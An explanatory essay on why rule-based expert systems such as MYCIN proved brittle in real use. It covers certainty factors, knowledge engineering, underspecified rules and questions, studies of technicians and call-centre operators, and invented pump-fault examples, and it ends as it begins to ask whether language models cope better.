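# Why expert systems failed in use: underspecified tasks and incomplete knowledge bases

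## What is a rule-based expert system, and how does a diagnostic session run?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human specialists. Research groups built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies widely adopted the method in the 1980s. Many of these programs were used for consultation. Someone with a sick patient or a broken machine answered typed questions at a terminal and got back a diagnosis, usually with advice on what to do next.

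The historical model is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for severe infections. It did well in tests against specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that a laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify the bacterium in a sample. A very ill patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to choose a drug on partial evidence, and MYCIN was meant to help with that decision.

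A rule-based expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts about the field, and the inference engine chooses which rules to apply and which questions to ask. The Stanford group separated the two so that changing a specialist's rules would not require rewriting the program. They also reused the engine by itself, under the name EMYCIN, for quite different subjects. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore describe one of the resulting systems, SACON, which helped engineers select a method of structural analysis.

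### A knowledge base for a dead pump

A very small invented example shows how the parts work together. An electric motor drives a pump, and current reaches the motor's terminals through a fuse and then a cable. The knowledge base holds these rules:

- R1: If the motor does not turn and the terminal voltage is zero, the fuse is blown (0.8).
- R2: If the motor does not turn, the terminal voltage is zero and the fuse is whole, the cable is broken (0.7).
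- R3: If the motor does not turn and the terminal voltage is normal, the winding is burnt out (0.7).

The number after each rule is a certainty factor, which shows how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A factor of 1 would mean that the evidence makes the conclusion certain.

An inference engine can start from the known facts and apply the rules to draw conclusions, which is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion and looks for the findings it requires. Here the goal is to find the cause of the stoppage, so the engine tries R1, which could supply a cause, and checks its conditions. The program has no information about whether the motor turns and no rule for inferring it, so it asks the technician. She types no. The next condition concerns the voltage. With the supply switched on, she measures zero at the terminals with a meter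 and types that in. Both conditions now hold, and the engine records "fuse blown" at 0.8.

It carries on, since another rule may point elsewhere. R2 shares two conditions with R1 and the answers are already on file, which leaves one new question: is the fuse whole? The technician switches off the supply, takes out the fuse and finds the wire melted. She types no, and R2 drops out. R3 requires a normal voltage, the recorded voltage is zero, and the engine discards the rule without asking anything. The program prints its diagnosis, the technician fits a new fuse, and the motor runs. (Had the fuse been whole, her answer would have overridden the conclusion from R1, and R2 would have put the fault in the cable at 0.7.)

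Nobody wrote a questionnaire for this session. The questions, and their order, came out of the rules and the answers so far.

### The same procedure in MYCIN

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and its chains of rules were longer. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces one chain from its first rule. The whole consultation is an attempt to apply a single "goal rule", whose first condition is that the patient has an organism requiring treatment. A second rule makes treatment depend on whether the organism is causing significant disease. A third makes significance probable if the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. No rule can infer where the sample came from, so the program asks the physician.

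Whether MYCIN first asks the physician for a fact or tries to infer it depends on the kind of fact. If it is something a laboratory might report, such as the identity of a bacterium, MYCIN asks first and uses its rules only if the physician does not know. If it is a matter of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, MYCIN tries its rules first. Physicians were annoyed when the basic questions did not come at the start, so Shortliffe had the program ask a standard set of them early, regardless of the order the rules would have produced.

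van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints parts of a sample session. The patient is a man of 55 with bacteria growing in a blood sample. Asked for the laboratory's identification, the physician types UNKNOWN, but he can report that the bacteria are rod-shaped and that a standard staining test was negative. Asked how they got into the blood, he answers that it was through the gut and attaches a 6, on a scale up to 10, to show that he is not sure. After some fifty questions the program lists four likely organisms, with *E. coli* at the head, and recommends one drug, gentamicin, that covers all of them, in a dose worked out from the patient's weight.

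If the physician answers UNKNOWN to a question and the program cannot fill the gap from other rules, it skips the rule that needed the fact and draws no conclusion from it. If he types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying to apply. In one of van Melle's examples, the question is whether someone added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to the sample. After the first WHY, the program replies that the answer helps to decide whether the organism is a contaminant. A second WHY leads to the question of significant disease, and a third to the question of treatment. The physician can continue up the chain of rules as far as he likes, but each explanation is a stored rule put into English, so it leaves out any condition missing from the rule.

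### Certainty factors

MYCIN's certainty factors run from −1, for a statement known to be false, to +1, for one known to be true. Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against balances. van Melle describes certainty factors as informally based on probability theory but distinct from conditional probabilities. For example, if the probability that a fuse is blown is 0.7, the probability that it is not blown is 0.3, whereas a certainty factor of 0.7 for a blown fuse gives a factor of −0.7 for its not being blown. Shortliffe had physicians enter whole numbers between −10 and 10, which the program then divided by ten, partly to discourage comparison with probabilities. If the user types an answer without a number, the program treats it as certain and assigns it +1.

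The arithmetic goes in steps. Take one of Shortliffe's cases, a rule with three conditions for which the program holds certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The engine uses the lowest, 0.6, as its confidence in the conditions together. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor, here 0.8, and records the conclusion at 0.48. Now suppose that a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5. For two positive factors x and y the combined value is

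x + y(1 − x)

which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.48 + 0.26 = 0.74. The second rule has closed half of the gap that the first one left below full certainty. The two rules can come in either order with the same result, and further evidence moves the figure closer to 1 without reaching it, unless one of the pieces is itself certain. When one factor is positive and the other negative, the formula needs a modified form.

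Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982), in *The Organization of Expert Systems*, a tutorial for designers, report that statisticians objected to inventing a new calculus when probability theory already had Bayes' rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. Stefik and colleagues reply that Bayes' rule needs many conditional probabilities that nobody has measured, and that people who use it often avoid this problem by assuming that observations are independent, which may well be false. However, certainty factors did not remove the need for an independence assumption. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the factors' original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them, and that a consistent interpretation requires, among other things, that the pieces of evidence be independent given the hypothesis. Without that independence, two rules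 that describe the same symptom in different words would count it twice. Certainty factors nevertheless became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia entry.

### Where the rules came from

A knowledge engineer, usually a programmer, interviewed the specialist, learned enough of the field's vocabulary to ask sensible questions, and turned the answers into rules. For MYCIN, Shortliffe brought a working program to his meetings with the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline so that they could see the effects of the rules they had given him at the previous meeting.

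The group's chapter on *Knowledge Engineering* shows a user entering one rule in 1974. The user types four conditions in rough English: the organism is a "gram negative rod" (its staining result and shape), it grows without oxygen, it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gut. The rule's conclusion is that the organism is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program then prints the rule in its standard form, with the first condition split into two and the certainty written as .9, and prompts the user to approve it.

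The specialist and the engineer then corrected the program in cycles. The specialist proposed a new or changed rule, and the engineer put it in, ran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and took any problems back to the specialist. Then the specialist tried the program on new cases until a problem turned up, and the cycle began again. It ended when a substantial number of cases had produced no problems. In time the group had an indexed library of test cases that the computer could run overnight, recording every piece of advice that a rule change had altered.

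The builders expected this to be enough partly because of DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. DENDRAL's builders had concluded that a program's power came much more from specialised knowledge than from general problem-solving methods, so a program that fell short would need more knowledge. Rules seemed an ideal way to supply it. Each was meant to be a self-contained piece of expertise, so a specialist who saw a wrong answer could add or amend a rule without studying the rest. Nobody in the group expected the first draft to be complete. They wrote that the knowledge an expert system requires is "impossible to define as one complete block", and they relied on the cycle to fill the gaps as cases exposed them.

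Experience led the Stanford group to qualify two of these assumptions. Some specialists needed to see similar rules before writing a new one, largely because it was hard to put a number on a piece of evidence without something to compare it with. Specialists also sometimes had to understand how the engine would use a rule, which the group had hoped would be unnecessary. But builders worried most about how slow the whole process was. Bennett and Engelmore call it a "well-known and crucial bottleneck", and the Stanford group wrote several programs to speed it up.

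The rules produced from the interviews could also omit exceptions. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN's rules, describes the links between findings and conclusions as simplified versions of underlying models of disease. A physician who tells an engineer that one finding suggests a certain organism has reasons for believing it, and knows from those reasons when the link will not hold. The rule records the link, but it includes the exceptions only if somebody thought of them during the interview.

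### Brittleness

The pump session went well partly because the task was easy. According to the tutorial by Stefik and colleagues, the simplest kind of expert system is adequate only when the data and the knowledge are reliable, neither changes over time, and there are few enough possible answers to try them all. The technician's meter was accurate, the fault did not change while she looked for it, and there were only three candidates. Stefik and colleagues add that most real tasks do not meet these conditions, though many people who have not looked closely at problem-solving believe that most problems do. In diagnosis, one fault can hide the symptoms of another, some faults come and go, and the test equipment can itself be faulty.

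Brittleness is a sharp fall in the quality of advice when a case departs from what the designers foresaw. The fall is sharp because the procedure does not lower the program's confidence as cases become more unusual. R1 yields 0.8 whenever its two conditions hold, whether the breakdown is the ordinary one the specialist had in mind or an odd one that nobody mentioned.

This is different from an ordinary programming error. If a typist had entered "zero" in R3 where the specialist said "normal", the program would give bad advice, but anyone who compared the stored rule with the specialist's words would find the mistake and could fix it by changing one word. The same comparison finds no mistake in a brittle system, because the rules are stored as the specialist gave them. The engine also applies them correctly, and its arithmetic is right.

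The Stanford group had already met a mild form of this problem with DENDRAL. To save memory, they had given the program only the knowledge they expected it to need, including a short function that returned the atomic weights of common elements. New test cases often required items that were missing, and someone had to add them. Chemists can easily recognise a missing element by checking a list of the elements, but there is no such list of the ways a pump can fail or a patient can be ill. Shortliffe saw this difficulty in his own program, MYCIN. A full description of a patient in MYCIN's terms would be complete only if those terms covered everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

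Three causes of brittleness account for much of what went wrong when people used such systems on real faults and patients. Rules and questions were often underspecified, meaning they omitted a condition the user had to supply for them to work as intended. Builders and users also made a completeness assumption, treating the causes, findings and exceptions in the knowledge base as the only ones that existed. Finally, the program was weakly coupled to its surroundings, because the user's typed answers were its only evidence about the machine or the patient, including the effects of its own advice.

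## What happened when technicians used an expert system on real faults?

In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in equipment. Much as in the pump example, the program ran the diagnosis and the user supplied the data it asked for. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) later summed up the result in *Behind Human Error*, a report on accidents and computer technology, writing that this way of working was "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". A complicating factor is anything that makes a case differ from its textbook version, such as a dead sensor or a second fault.

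Their short summary gives the conclusion and the reasoning behind it, but leaves the number of technicians, the faults and the course of the sessions to the original paper. It therefore supports a claim about how such systems fail, but not about how often. It also doesn't show whether the technicians would have done better without the program, since a beginner might still do better with a brittle system than with no help. Woods, who had helped run the study, was by then arguing for a different way of designing these machines.

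The same three researchers returned to the subject in a chapter called "Explorations in Joint Human-Machine Cognitive Systems". Zachary, Black and Robertson (1990) placed it among the chapters on designing cooperative computer systems in *Cognition, Computing, and Cooperation*. Because the team is the same, the chapter is not an independent confirmation of the earlier study. The two publications are best counted as one study unless the chapter rests on new sessions with new technicians.

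### The user as a source of data

According to Woods and colleagues, such programs are based on the assumption that the expert system can solve the problem alone if it receives the correct data. The user may form her own theory about the fault in parallel, but it never enters the dialogue.

Woods and colleagues call this arrangement a prosthesis because the program replaces the user's own diagnostic reasoning, as an artificial leg replaces a missing one.

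The technician needs some understanding of the equipment to supply "correct data". Before she can type an answer, she has to work out what the question refers to, choose where to put the meter, and decide whether to believe the reading. The system therefore depends on her judgement at every question, although it was designed to use her as a source of data.

Woods and colleagues list what a user and a program have to cope with on a real job: situations that nobody foresaw, special local conditions, mistakes in carrying out the instructions, and errors in the program itself. A larger knowledge base might help with some of these, but it would do little about mistakes in carrying out the instructions, because the user makes them.

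Suppose, in the pump example, that the pump with the blown fuse stands beside another pump and both fuses sit in the same box. The session runs as it did the first time until the technician reaches the question of whether the fuse is whole. She switches off the supply, takes out the other pump's fuse by mistake, finds it intact and types yes. All of R2's conditions are now met, so the program reports a cable fault at 0.7. She spends the afternoon replacing a sound cable, and the motor still does not turn.

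Measuring the voltage at the end of the cable nearest the fuse would have saved the afternoon. With the supply on, that end would still have voltage if the cable was broken, but none if the fuse had blown. A technician who pictured the circuit might well have checked this before starting on the cable. None of the three rules includes the voltage at that point, so the program never prompts the user to measure it.

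All three causes of brittleness contribute to this invented case. The question was underspecified because it did not identify the fuse. The rules treated the cable as the only possible fault left once the fuse was ruled out. And the program was coupled to the pump only through her answer, "yes", which would have been the same whichever fuse she was holding.

A colleague giving the same advice by telephone might have asked which fuse she had pulled. Woods and colleagues, drawing on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, argue that ordinary conversation depends on people repairing misunderstandings in this way. Speakers always leave things out, listeners fill the gaps from what they know about the world and the speaker's purpose, and both are practised at noticing misunderstandings. The pump program cannot detect misunderstandings, so the technician has to notice them all herself, including her own.

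### Were computers the problem?

Woods and colleagues think any set of instructions is brittle in this way when people follow it by rote, whether it comes on paper or from an expert system that assembles it during the job. If they are right, a better inference engine would not have fixed the problem.

Part of their evidence comes from studies of nuclear power plant operators following paper procedures in simulated and actual accidents. Sometimes the operators kept to the procedure after circumstances had changed and it no longer fitted. At other times they saw correctly that it did not fit but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect of what they did instead. Because of this second problem, telling technicians who use expert systems to trust their own judgement would not be enough. They also need to know enough about the equipment to depart from the system's advice safely.

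An experiment on assembling an electrical circuit suggests that this knowledge may include how the steps relate to the device. Woods and colleagues report that Smith and Goodman found that people given only a sequence of steps made more errors in carrying them out than people given explanations that related the steps to the device's structure and function. Assembly is simpler than diagnosis, and nobody in the experiment was using an expert system. Still, a question-and-answer session gives its user something close to a sequence of steps without explanations. The technician at the pump learns that she should inspect a fuse, then perhaps a cable, but has to know or work out for herself that one feeds the other.

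Woods and colleagues accept that more careful wording removes some errors, but they doubt that it can remove them all. The program could, for example, ask for "the left-hand fuse in the grey box, with the supply switched off". But few organisations have the resources to find every ambiguity. Even if they did, wording that covered every exceptional situation would make the instructions harder to understand and carry out in ordinary ones. Woods and colleagues mention an aviation incident in which the crew used about 26 different procedures. Adding every exception to each of those would have given the crew far more to read while they were trying to fly the aircraft.

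Following instructions strictly also causes problems. Woods and colleagues describe Hirschhorn's study of a nuclear plant where, after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, managers required staff to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another, and situations came up that their writers had not anticipated. Staff could request changes, but the process was slow. They developed what Hirschhorn calls a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

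That plant kept running partly because its workers knew what the boss wanted. When a procedure was faulty, they could see its purpose and find another way to achieve it. A technician who receives one question at a time has much less information. She can depart from the program's procedure, but she may not know what a question is for, and so may not know which departures are harmless.

### A diagnosis without its best clue

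Woods and colleagues examine one complicating factor in detail, using an accident in a nuclear plant. Control-room crews diagnosed the fault without advice from an expert system, but the case is useful here because the same fault occurs in an easy version and a hard one.

In a pressurised water reactor, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through tubes in a steam generator and heats a separate supply of water outside them, which should not be radioactive. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean supply, where radiation monitors detect it. Unless the monitor is faulty, this signal points to a broken tube and almost nothing else. Whatever the crew check next is consistent with that diagnosis, so they should reach it early and reliably.

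In the hard version, the plant loses electric power just before the tube breaks. The loss of power stops the flow of water or air that would have carried radiation to the monitors, so they show no sign of it. The crew see falling pressure and a low water level, which could have many causes. They can establish that something has broken but not what, and some other kind of reactor coolant loss looks most likely. The remaining clue is an unusually high water level in one of the steam generators, but it takes time to develop, and a busy crew may miss or misread it.

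Woods and colleagues report that experienced crews showed this pattern in both real and simulated accidents. A computer model of a diagnostician with limited knowledge and processing capacity gave the same results. This suggests that the hard version is difficult in itself and that the delay does not come from a weakness in the particular crews.

A rule-based expert system advising the crew might have a rule that radiation on the clean side means a broken tube. It would prompt the operator to enter whether the monitors show any radiation. The operator would accurately answer no, and the system would discard the rule and move on to other causes of low pressure. The rule is underspecified because it works as its author intended only while the monitors are receiving a sample, and nobody wrote that condition down.

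A second difficulty is that the operator's answers can go out of date. If the program asks about the water level in the steam generators early in the accident, she will truthfully report that it is normal. A few minutes later that answer is out of date, but the program would go on reasoning from it, and nothing would prompt it to ask her again. The operator has the advantage of still being in the control room, where she may see the level rise.

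That advantage is not guaranteed. Woods and colleagues stress that people, like machines, have limited attention and knowledge, and that they act sensibly on the part of the situation they are aware of. If the program keeps the operator busy fetching readings about other suspected causes, she may well not be watching the level when it starts to climb.

### Prosthesis and instrument

The alternative to a prosthesis is an instrument, a machine that the user reasons with. The user decides what to investigate, and the machine helps her see the state of the equipment or work out the consequences of an idea.

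For the pump, an instrument might be an on-screen circuit diagram showing the measured voltage at each point and the parts the program had flagged as possibly faulty. The program could still apply its three rules and diagnose a faulty cable. But the technician who had pulled the wrong fuse would see no voltage at the near end of the cable, and could tell that the diagnosis did not fit. She could also take measurements the program had not called for.

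*Behind Human Error* contains an exchange between people that shows why this freedom matters, although Woods and colleagues use it to illustrate the different problem of when to commit to an action. After an explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft, oxygen pressure was falling. The controller responsible for the electrical supply advised closing a valve to one of the fuel cells. Glynn Lunney, the flight director, hesitated because the crew had already closed the valve on another cell. If they closed this one too and the pressure then recovered, they would have lost two-thirds of the main craft's power supply for nothing.

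Lunney asked whether the pressure might be levelling out. The controller replied that it was falling more slowly, but that this was to be expected now that there was less pressure left. Lunney asked again whether he was sure. The controller checked with his own support team, who all agreed, and Lunney gave the order. (The explosion had in fact already shut both valves, which neither man knew.)

Lunney did not have the controller's specialist knowledge, but he could propose a rival explanation, which the controller then had to test against the data. A user of the pump program cannot have her own explanation tested in this way. Even MYCIN's WHY command would not show her whether it fitted the readings.

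In a lecture the same year, *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, Woods (1994) argued that putting an intelligent machine into a workplace changes the jobs of everyone around it, though people tend to picture the machine working alone. In his view, its designers are creating a new joint system of people and machines, whether they mean to or not. He cites the 1987 study in support. Testing the program alone, with an expert supplying the data, therefore leaves out the users' part in that system.

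Woods also says that when experienced staff in several fields notice something odd, they often check first whether it is a side effect of what other people or machines have been doing to the process, rather than a fault. They can do this only if they can see what the machines are doing. He complains that much automation is "strong, silent and non-directable", and proposes that designers let people see what a machine has concluded and what it is doing, so that they can coordinate its work with their own. His examples come mainly from aviation and medicine, and many involve machines that act by themselves. A consultation program only gives advice, but its user also needs to see how it is interpreting the situation, especially before spending an afternoon replacing a cable.

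The case for instruments is weaker than the case against prostheses, because technicians' trouble with one design does not show that they would have succeeded with another. An instrument also requires more skill to use. The circuit diagram helps a technician who knows what a missing voltage implies, but it may be of little use to a beginner, who most needs an expert's advice. A company that bought an expert system because it was short of skilled technicians could reasonably object that it had wanted a prosthesis.

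Woods and colleagues hold that in work with a lot of inherent variation, neither prepared routines nor human adaptability is enough, however much an organisation spends on them, so they would not have such a company rely on its technicians' ingenuity alone. The organisation has to combine routines with people who adapt them, as mission control did during the Apollo programme. A diagnostic program could keep its rules and prepared sequence of questions for ordinary breakdowns, while letting the technician leave the sequence, test her own idea and come back.

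## Why can correct rules and true answers still lead to a wrong diagnosis?

The technician who pulled the wrong fuse made a mistake that a more careful one might have avoided. But a session can go just as badly when the user makes no mistake and every rule is sound. This happens when an underspecified rule or question leaves out a condition and the user does not supply it.

### The start button

Suppose the pump's motor gets current only while somebody holds down the start button. The motor's winding has burnt out, but the fuse and the cable are sound. The program first asks whether the motor turns. The technician presses the button, nothing happens, and she types "no". The program then asks for the voltage at the motor's terminals. She needs both hands for the meter's probes, so she lets go of the button, takes the reading and types "zero".

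Her answer is true, but it would also be true of a working pump, since no current reaches a motor unless its start button is held down. The answer completes the conditions of R1, so the program records a blown fuse at 0.8. It then asks whether the fuse is whole. This time she takes out the right fuse, finds it intact and types yes, which overrides R1 and completes the conditions of R2. The program now reports a broken cable at 0.7. The engine rejects R3, the only rule that leads to a burnt-out winding, because R3 requires a normal voltage. If she had held the button down, the meter would have shown a normal voltage and R3 would have given the right diagnosis.

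The rules are correct as the specialist meant them. If a motor is dead and its terminals have no voltage while someone is pressing the button, the fault is in the fuse or the cable. He probably never thought to mention the button, because to him the terminal voltage of a motor that won't run means the voltage while it is supposed to be running.

An omission like this can stay hidden for years. When the fuse has blown or the cable has broken, the meter reads zero whether or not the technician is holding the button, so the program gets those cases right. Only a burnt-out winding exposes the missing words. Typing WHY at the voltage question wouldn't reveal them, since the program would only display R1.

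The radiation monitors in the nuclear accident were a similar case, because a zero reading ruled out a leak only while a sample was reaching the monitors. In both cases, the missing words were about the conditions of a measurement. Builders also left out what a descriptive word meant, what a step was for, and why a rule's conditions were in a particular order.

### What is a compromised host?

R3 requires a "normal" voltage, by which the specialist meant normal for the motor. A technician on a site where the supply is always weak may call a low reading normal because it is normal for that site.

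MYCIN's questions to physicians included a harder term of this sort, "compromised host", which means someone with weakened defences against infection. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 study of MYCIN's rules, prints part of a session in which a physician answers that a patient with meningitis is not a compromised host. From this answer, one rule concludes with certainty 1 that the patient's immune system is not suppressed. From that, a second rule concludes, also with certainty 1, that he has not received corticosteroids, a group of drugs that weaken the immune response. The program therefore skips its question about steroids and drops a rule under which steroids would have counted as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

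Clancey uses the session to show how MYCIN explains itself, and nothing goes wrong in it. But a physician whose patient is taking steroids might think of a compromised host as someone with a disease such as leukaemia, and type "no" in good faith. MYCIN would then record as certain that the patient had not received steroids, even though they were on his chart. Clancey describes "compromised host" as "a label for a poorly understood causal pattern", so two physicians could easily disagree about which patients it covers.

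The physician could have found the link to steroids by typing WHY twice, but he would have needed some reason to suspect that so much depended on his answer to a simple question.

One remedy is to replace the word with a number, and MYCIN's builders sometimes did. The rule for leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells, does not use the term. It requires a count below 2.5 units, which leaves the physician much less to interpret. But Clancey points out that because leukopenia appears nowhere in the program, MYCIN cannot explain the reason for the rule, which is that a low count is a sign of weakened defences.

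### A rule without its reason

Clancey found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations with few changes, and was surprised by how little they helped students. His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old.

The rule contains only the child's age and the prohibition, and Clancey fills in the steps between them. The drug binds in growing bones, which discolours the child's teeth and turns the permanent teeth black. Because this is an undesirable change to the body, the physician should not give the drug.

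Suppose that a seven-year-old has a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat. A physician who knows that the rule against the drug exists because it blackens children's teeth can weigh that harm against the child's life, but one who knows only the rule can't tell whether it prevents blackened teeth or a fatal reaction. Following the advice could therefore be a terrible mistake, even though the rule is sound and the child's age is correct.

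The reason also explains the age limit, which otherwise looks arbitrary. Clancey gives the limit as eight in the 1983 study but as seven in a later article, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), and nothing in the rule would help a reader decide which is right. In the later article, he also recalls that he joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay on why this one rule was so hard to understand.

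When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly didn't work through them with each patient. A physician doesn't need to rethink the chemistry of tetracycline each time, because it is the same in every child. An engineer who pressed harder in the interview might not have learned much more.

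Clancey also had doubts about adding the missing steps back as new rules. Many of those steps can't be checked in a patient. For instance, physicians often infer how the bacteria entered the body from the diagnosis, rather than the other way round. A student who worked through the whole course of an infection every time would also be slow at ordinary cases. Short rules suited those cases well, and they were short partly because they left out the reasons.

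By 1993 Clancey had changed his view of the reasons given for rules. In the 1970s, he says, the group had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now called them design rationales composed after the fact. They help a later reader see why somebody wrote the rule, and perhaps improve it, but they don't prove it right. Knowing the full story about tetracycline helps a physician judge the rule but doesn't replace his judgment.

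### When the order of conditions matters

The order of the conditions in an "and" rule doesn't change its logical meaning, but it can change which questions a program asks the user. One of MYCIN's rules requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The engine checks the age first, and if the patient is a child, it abandons the rule without asking about alcoholism. If the conditions were reversed, the rule would draw the same conclusions, but the program would ask whether a four-year-old was an alcoholic.

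Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause. It controls the questioning and is not evidence about the infection. Other rules contain restriction clauses, which rule out a competing explanation. For example, a certain rash suggests one kind of bacterium, but only if the patient does not have leukaemia, which could also cause the rash. Screening clauses, restriction clauses and evidence all look alike on the screen, so an engineer who changes a rule later has to guess which is which.

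In the pump example, a wrong guess could produce a false diagnosis. Suppose an engineer tidying the knowledge base moves R2 to the top and puts its condition about the fuse first. The technician switches off the supply, takes out the fuse, finds it whole, puts it back and types yes. The program then asks whether the motor turns, and she types no, because the supply is still off. It asks for the terminal voltage, which is zero for the same reason. All three answers are true and all of R2's conditions hold, so the program reports a broken cable whatever is wrong with the pump. The original order prevented this because she measured the voltage before she had any reason to switch off the supply.

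Screening clauses can also hide assumptions. The age clause assumes that nobody aged 17 or under is an alcoholic. If a 16-year-old boy drinks heavily, the program drops the rule without checking for alcoholism. According to Clancey, MYCIN counted alcoholism as evidence in meningitis because it lets bacteria from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the body's defences. Both effects can occur before the age of 18. Clancey suggests that a relation like the one between age and alcoholism, which is only usually true, should have had its own certainty factor.

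When several rules bore on the same point, MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them, so the order of its questions was partly arbitrary. Whether it asked about alcohol before steroids, for example, could depend on which rule somebody had typed in first. A physician trying to follow the program's reasoning from its questions could not tell which parts of the order mattered.

### Could the builders have written it all down?

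Builders can fix an omission with more careful wording once somebody has noticed it. Adding "with the start button held down" to the voltage question completely fixes the start-button case and takes a minute. Clancey similarly recommends taking the screening clauses out of MYCIN's rules and stating them separately as facts about the world.

Lucy Suchman's work suggests why it cannot be right about all of them. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she and a colleague, Henderson, analysed how inexperienced people used a copier. Their analysis was the starting point for a help program that Fikes (1983) presented to other Xerox staff in *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*. The program was to get a description of the copying job from the user, decide how to do it, and direct the user through the steps.

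An instruction of that kind has to leave out the details of any one occasion so that people can use it on others. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the research report that preceded Suchman's 1987 book of the same name, calls this insensitivity to circumstances "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation" in its summary. People always act in a particular place, with a particular machine in front of them, so whoever follows the instruction has to work out which object the words refer to and whether what she has just done counts as following it. Suchman complained that the cognitive science of her day treated the plan as if it were the action, and a description of the situation as if it were the situation.

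The same argument applies to any words the builders add. "With the start button held down" becomes unclear when the technician meets a pump with two start buttons, one on the casing and one in the control room, and a switch that selects which one works. The builders could add another sentence to cover this case, but she would also have to work out how its words apply to her pump.

Clancey describes the same regress in explanations. An explanation of why tetracycline discolours teeth could go on to which ions are involved, and then to the theory of chemical bonding. In practice people are satisfied much sooner, when the explanation reaches something they already know, such as why black teeth are unwelcome.

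This also limits Suchman's argument. Instructions always need filling in, but often that is no trouble. An experienced pump technician would hold down the button without noticing that the question left this out. Problems arise when the writer relies on knowledge that the reader doesn't have. The same rule can therefore be complete enough for the specialist who supplied it but underspecified for the technician who has to use it.

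Smith and Goodman's 1984 circuit-assembly experiment suggests that system builders with room for only a few more words should use them to give reasons rather than further steps. The experiment compared bare steps with two kinds of explanation. One group learned what each part of the job was meant to achieve, and another got the same sort of information mixed with an account of how the circuit worked. The group that learned only the aims remembered the instructions best and did best on a similar circuit, with the other explanation group close behind. The group given bare steps made the most errors and read the instructions most slowly.

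The result counts against the worry that any addition makes instructions slower to use. It also suggests that people can work out much of what to do from the purpose of a step, without much theory. Diagnosis is harder than assembly, but in the start-button case a stated purpose might well have been enough. If the program had added "to see whether power reaches the motor when you try to start it", the technician could have worked out that she needed to hold the button. The same words would help with the two-button pump, which the builders had never thought of.

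Clancey describes a program that took 40 of MYCIN's rules about bacterial meningitis and restated each one as part of the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site, multiply and cause symptoms. For alcoholism, the restatement covered how bacteria from the throat reach the lungs. The reader still had to know that the bacterium normally lives in people's throats and that it travels from the lungs to the brain's lining through the blood. Most of the rules gave evidence for only one step and left the rest to be assumed.

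### Faults described over the telephone

The filling-in is easiest to see when two people share it. In *Expert systems in (inter)action*, Whalen and Vinkhuyzen (2000) examined the use of expert systems to diagnose faults in document machines over the telephone. The caller can see the machine, or could before going to the phone, but the program is with an operator in a call centre. The program therefore receives only the operator's wording of the caller's description.

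According to *Expert systems in (inter)action*, developers were attracted to systems that would contain most or all of the knowledge a job required, so that users would need their own knowledge mainly to enter data and look things up. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen argue that developers focused too much on dividing the work between person and machine, and that the more important problem was how to build tools that account for the differences between what people do and how machines operate.

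The later study *Designing Technology as an Embedded Resource for Troubleshooting* (Castellani, Grasso and colleagues, 2008) shows how much work the data entry could involve. The researchers spent three weeks observing a European call centre that dealt with printers and other office devices. The operators searched a collection of known problems and solutions instead of using a rule-based expert system, but the collection too used technical terms that callers didn't know.

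Callers' first descriptions were usually incomplete and in everyday language. One caller might give a symptom ("chewing up the paper") and another a guess at the cause ("the rollers are stuck"). They volunteered irrelevant details, such as how many pages they had copied, and left out relevant ones, such as whether the original was lying on the glass or going through the feeder. The operators drew out the missing facts and translated them into the terms of the knowledge base. If a search failed, they tried other words. Once they found a solution, they translated it back into everyday language for the caller.

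Instructions caused as much difficulty as descriptions. A caller told to open a door on the machine might ask which door, and "left" depended on where the caller was standing. Operators mimed the actions as they talked, or walked over to a machine of the same model that the centre kept for the purpose. The telephone was often in a private office and the copier in a shared space, so the caller went back and forth or passed messages along a line of colleagues, and some callers refused to go on.

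Such observations show what the operators did, but not how many diagnoses would have failed without them. Still, an operator who only typed in the caller's words probably could not have managed. Questioning the program required the same skill that the developers hoped to store in it. Castellani and colleagues were particularly concerned about customers who used the knowledge base on their own, because nobody would be there to translate for them.

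### Do language models fill in the gaps?

Unlike the pump program, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. It can accept "chewing up the paper" without rewording and ask a question that no programmer wrote. If underspecification were a problem only for rule-based systems, a language model should cope much better.

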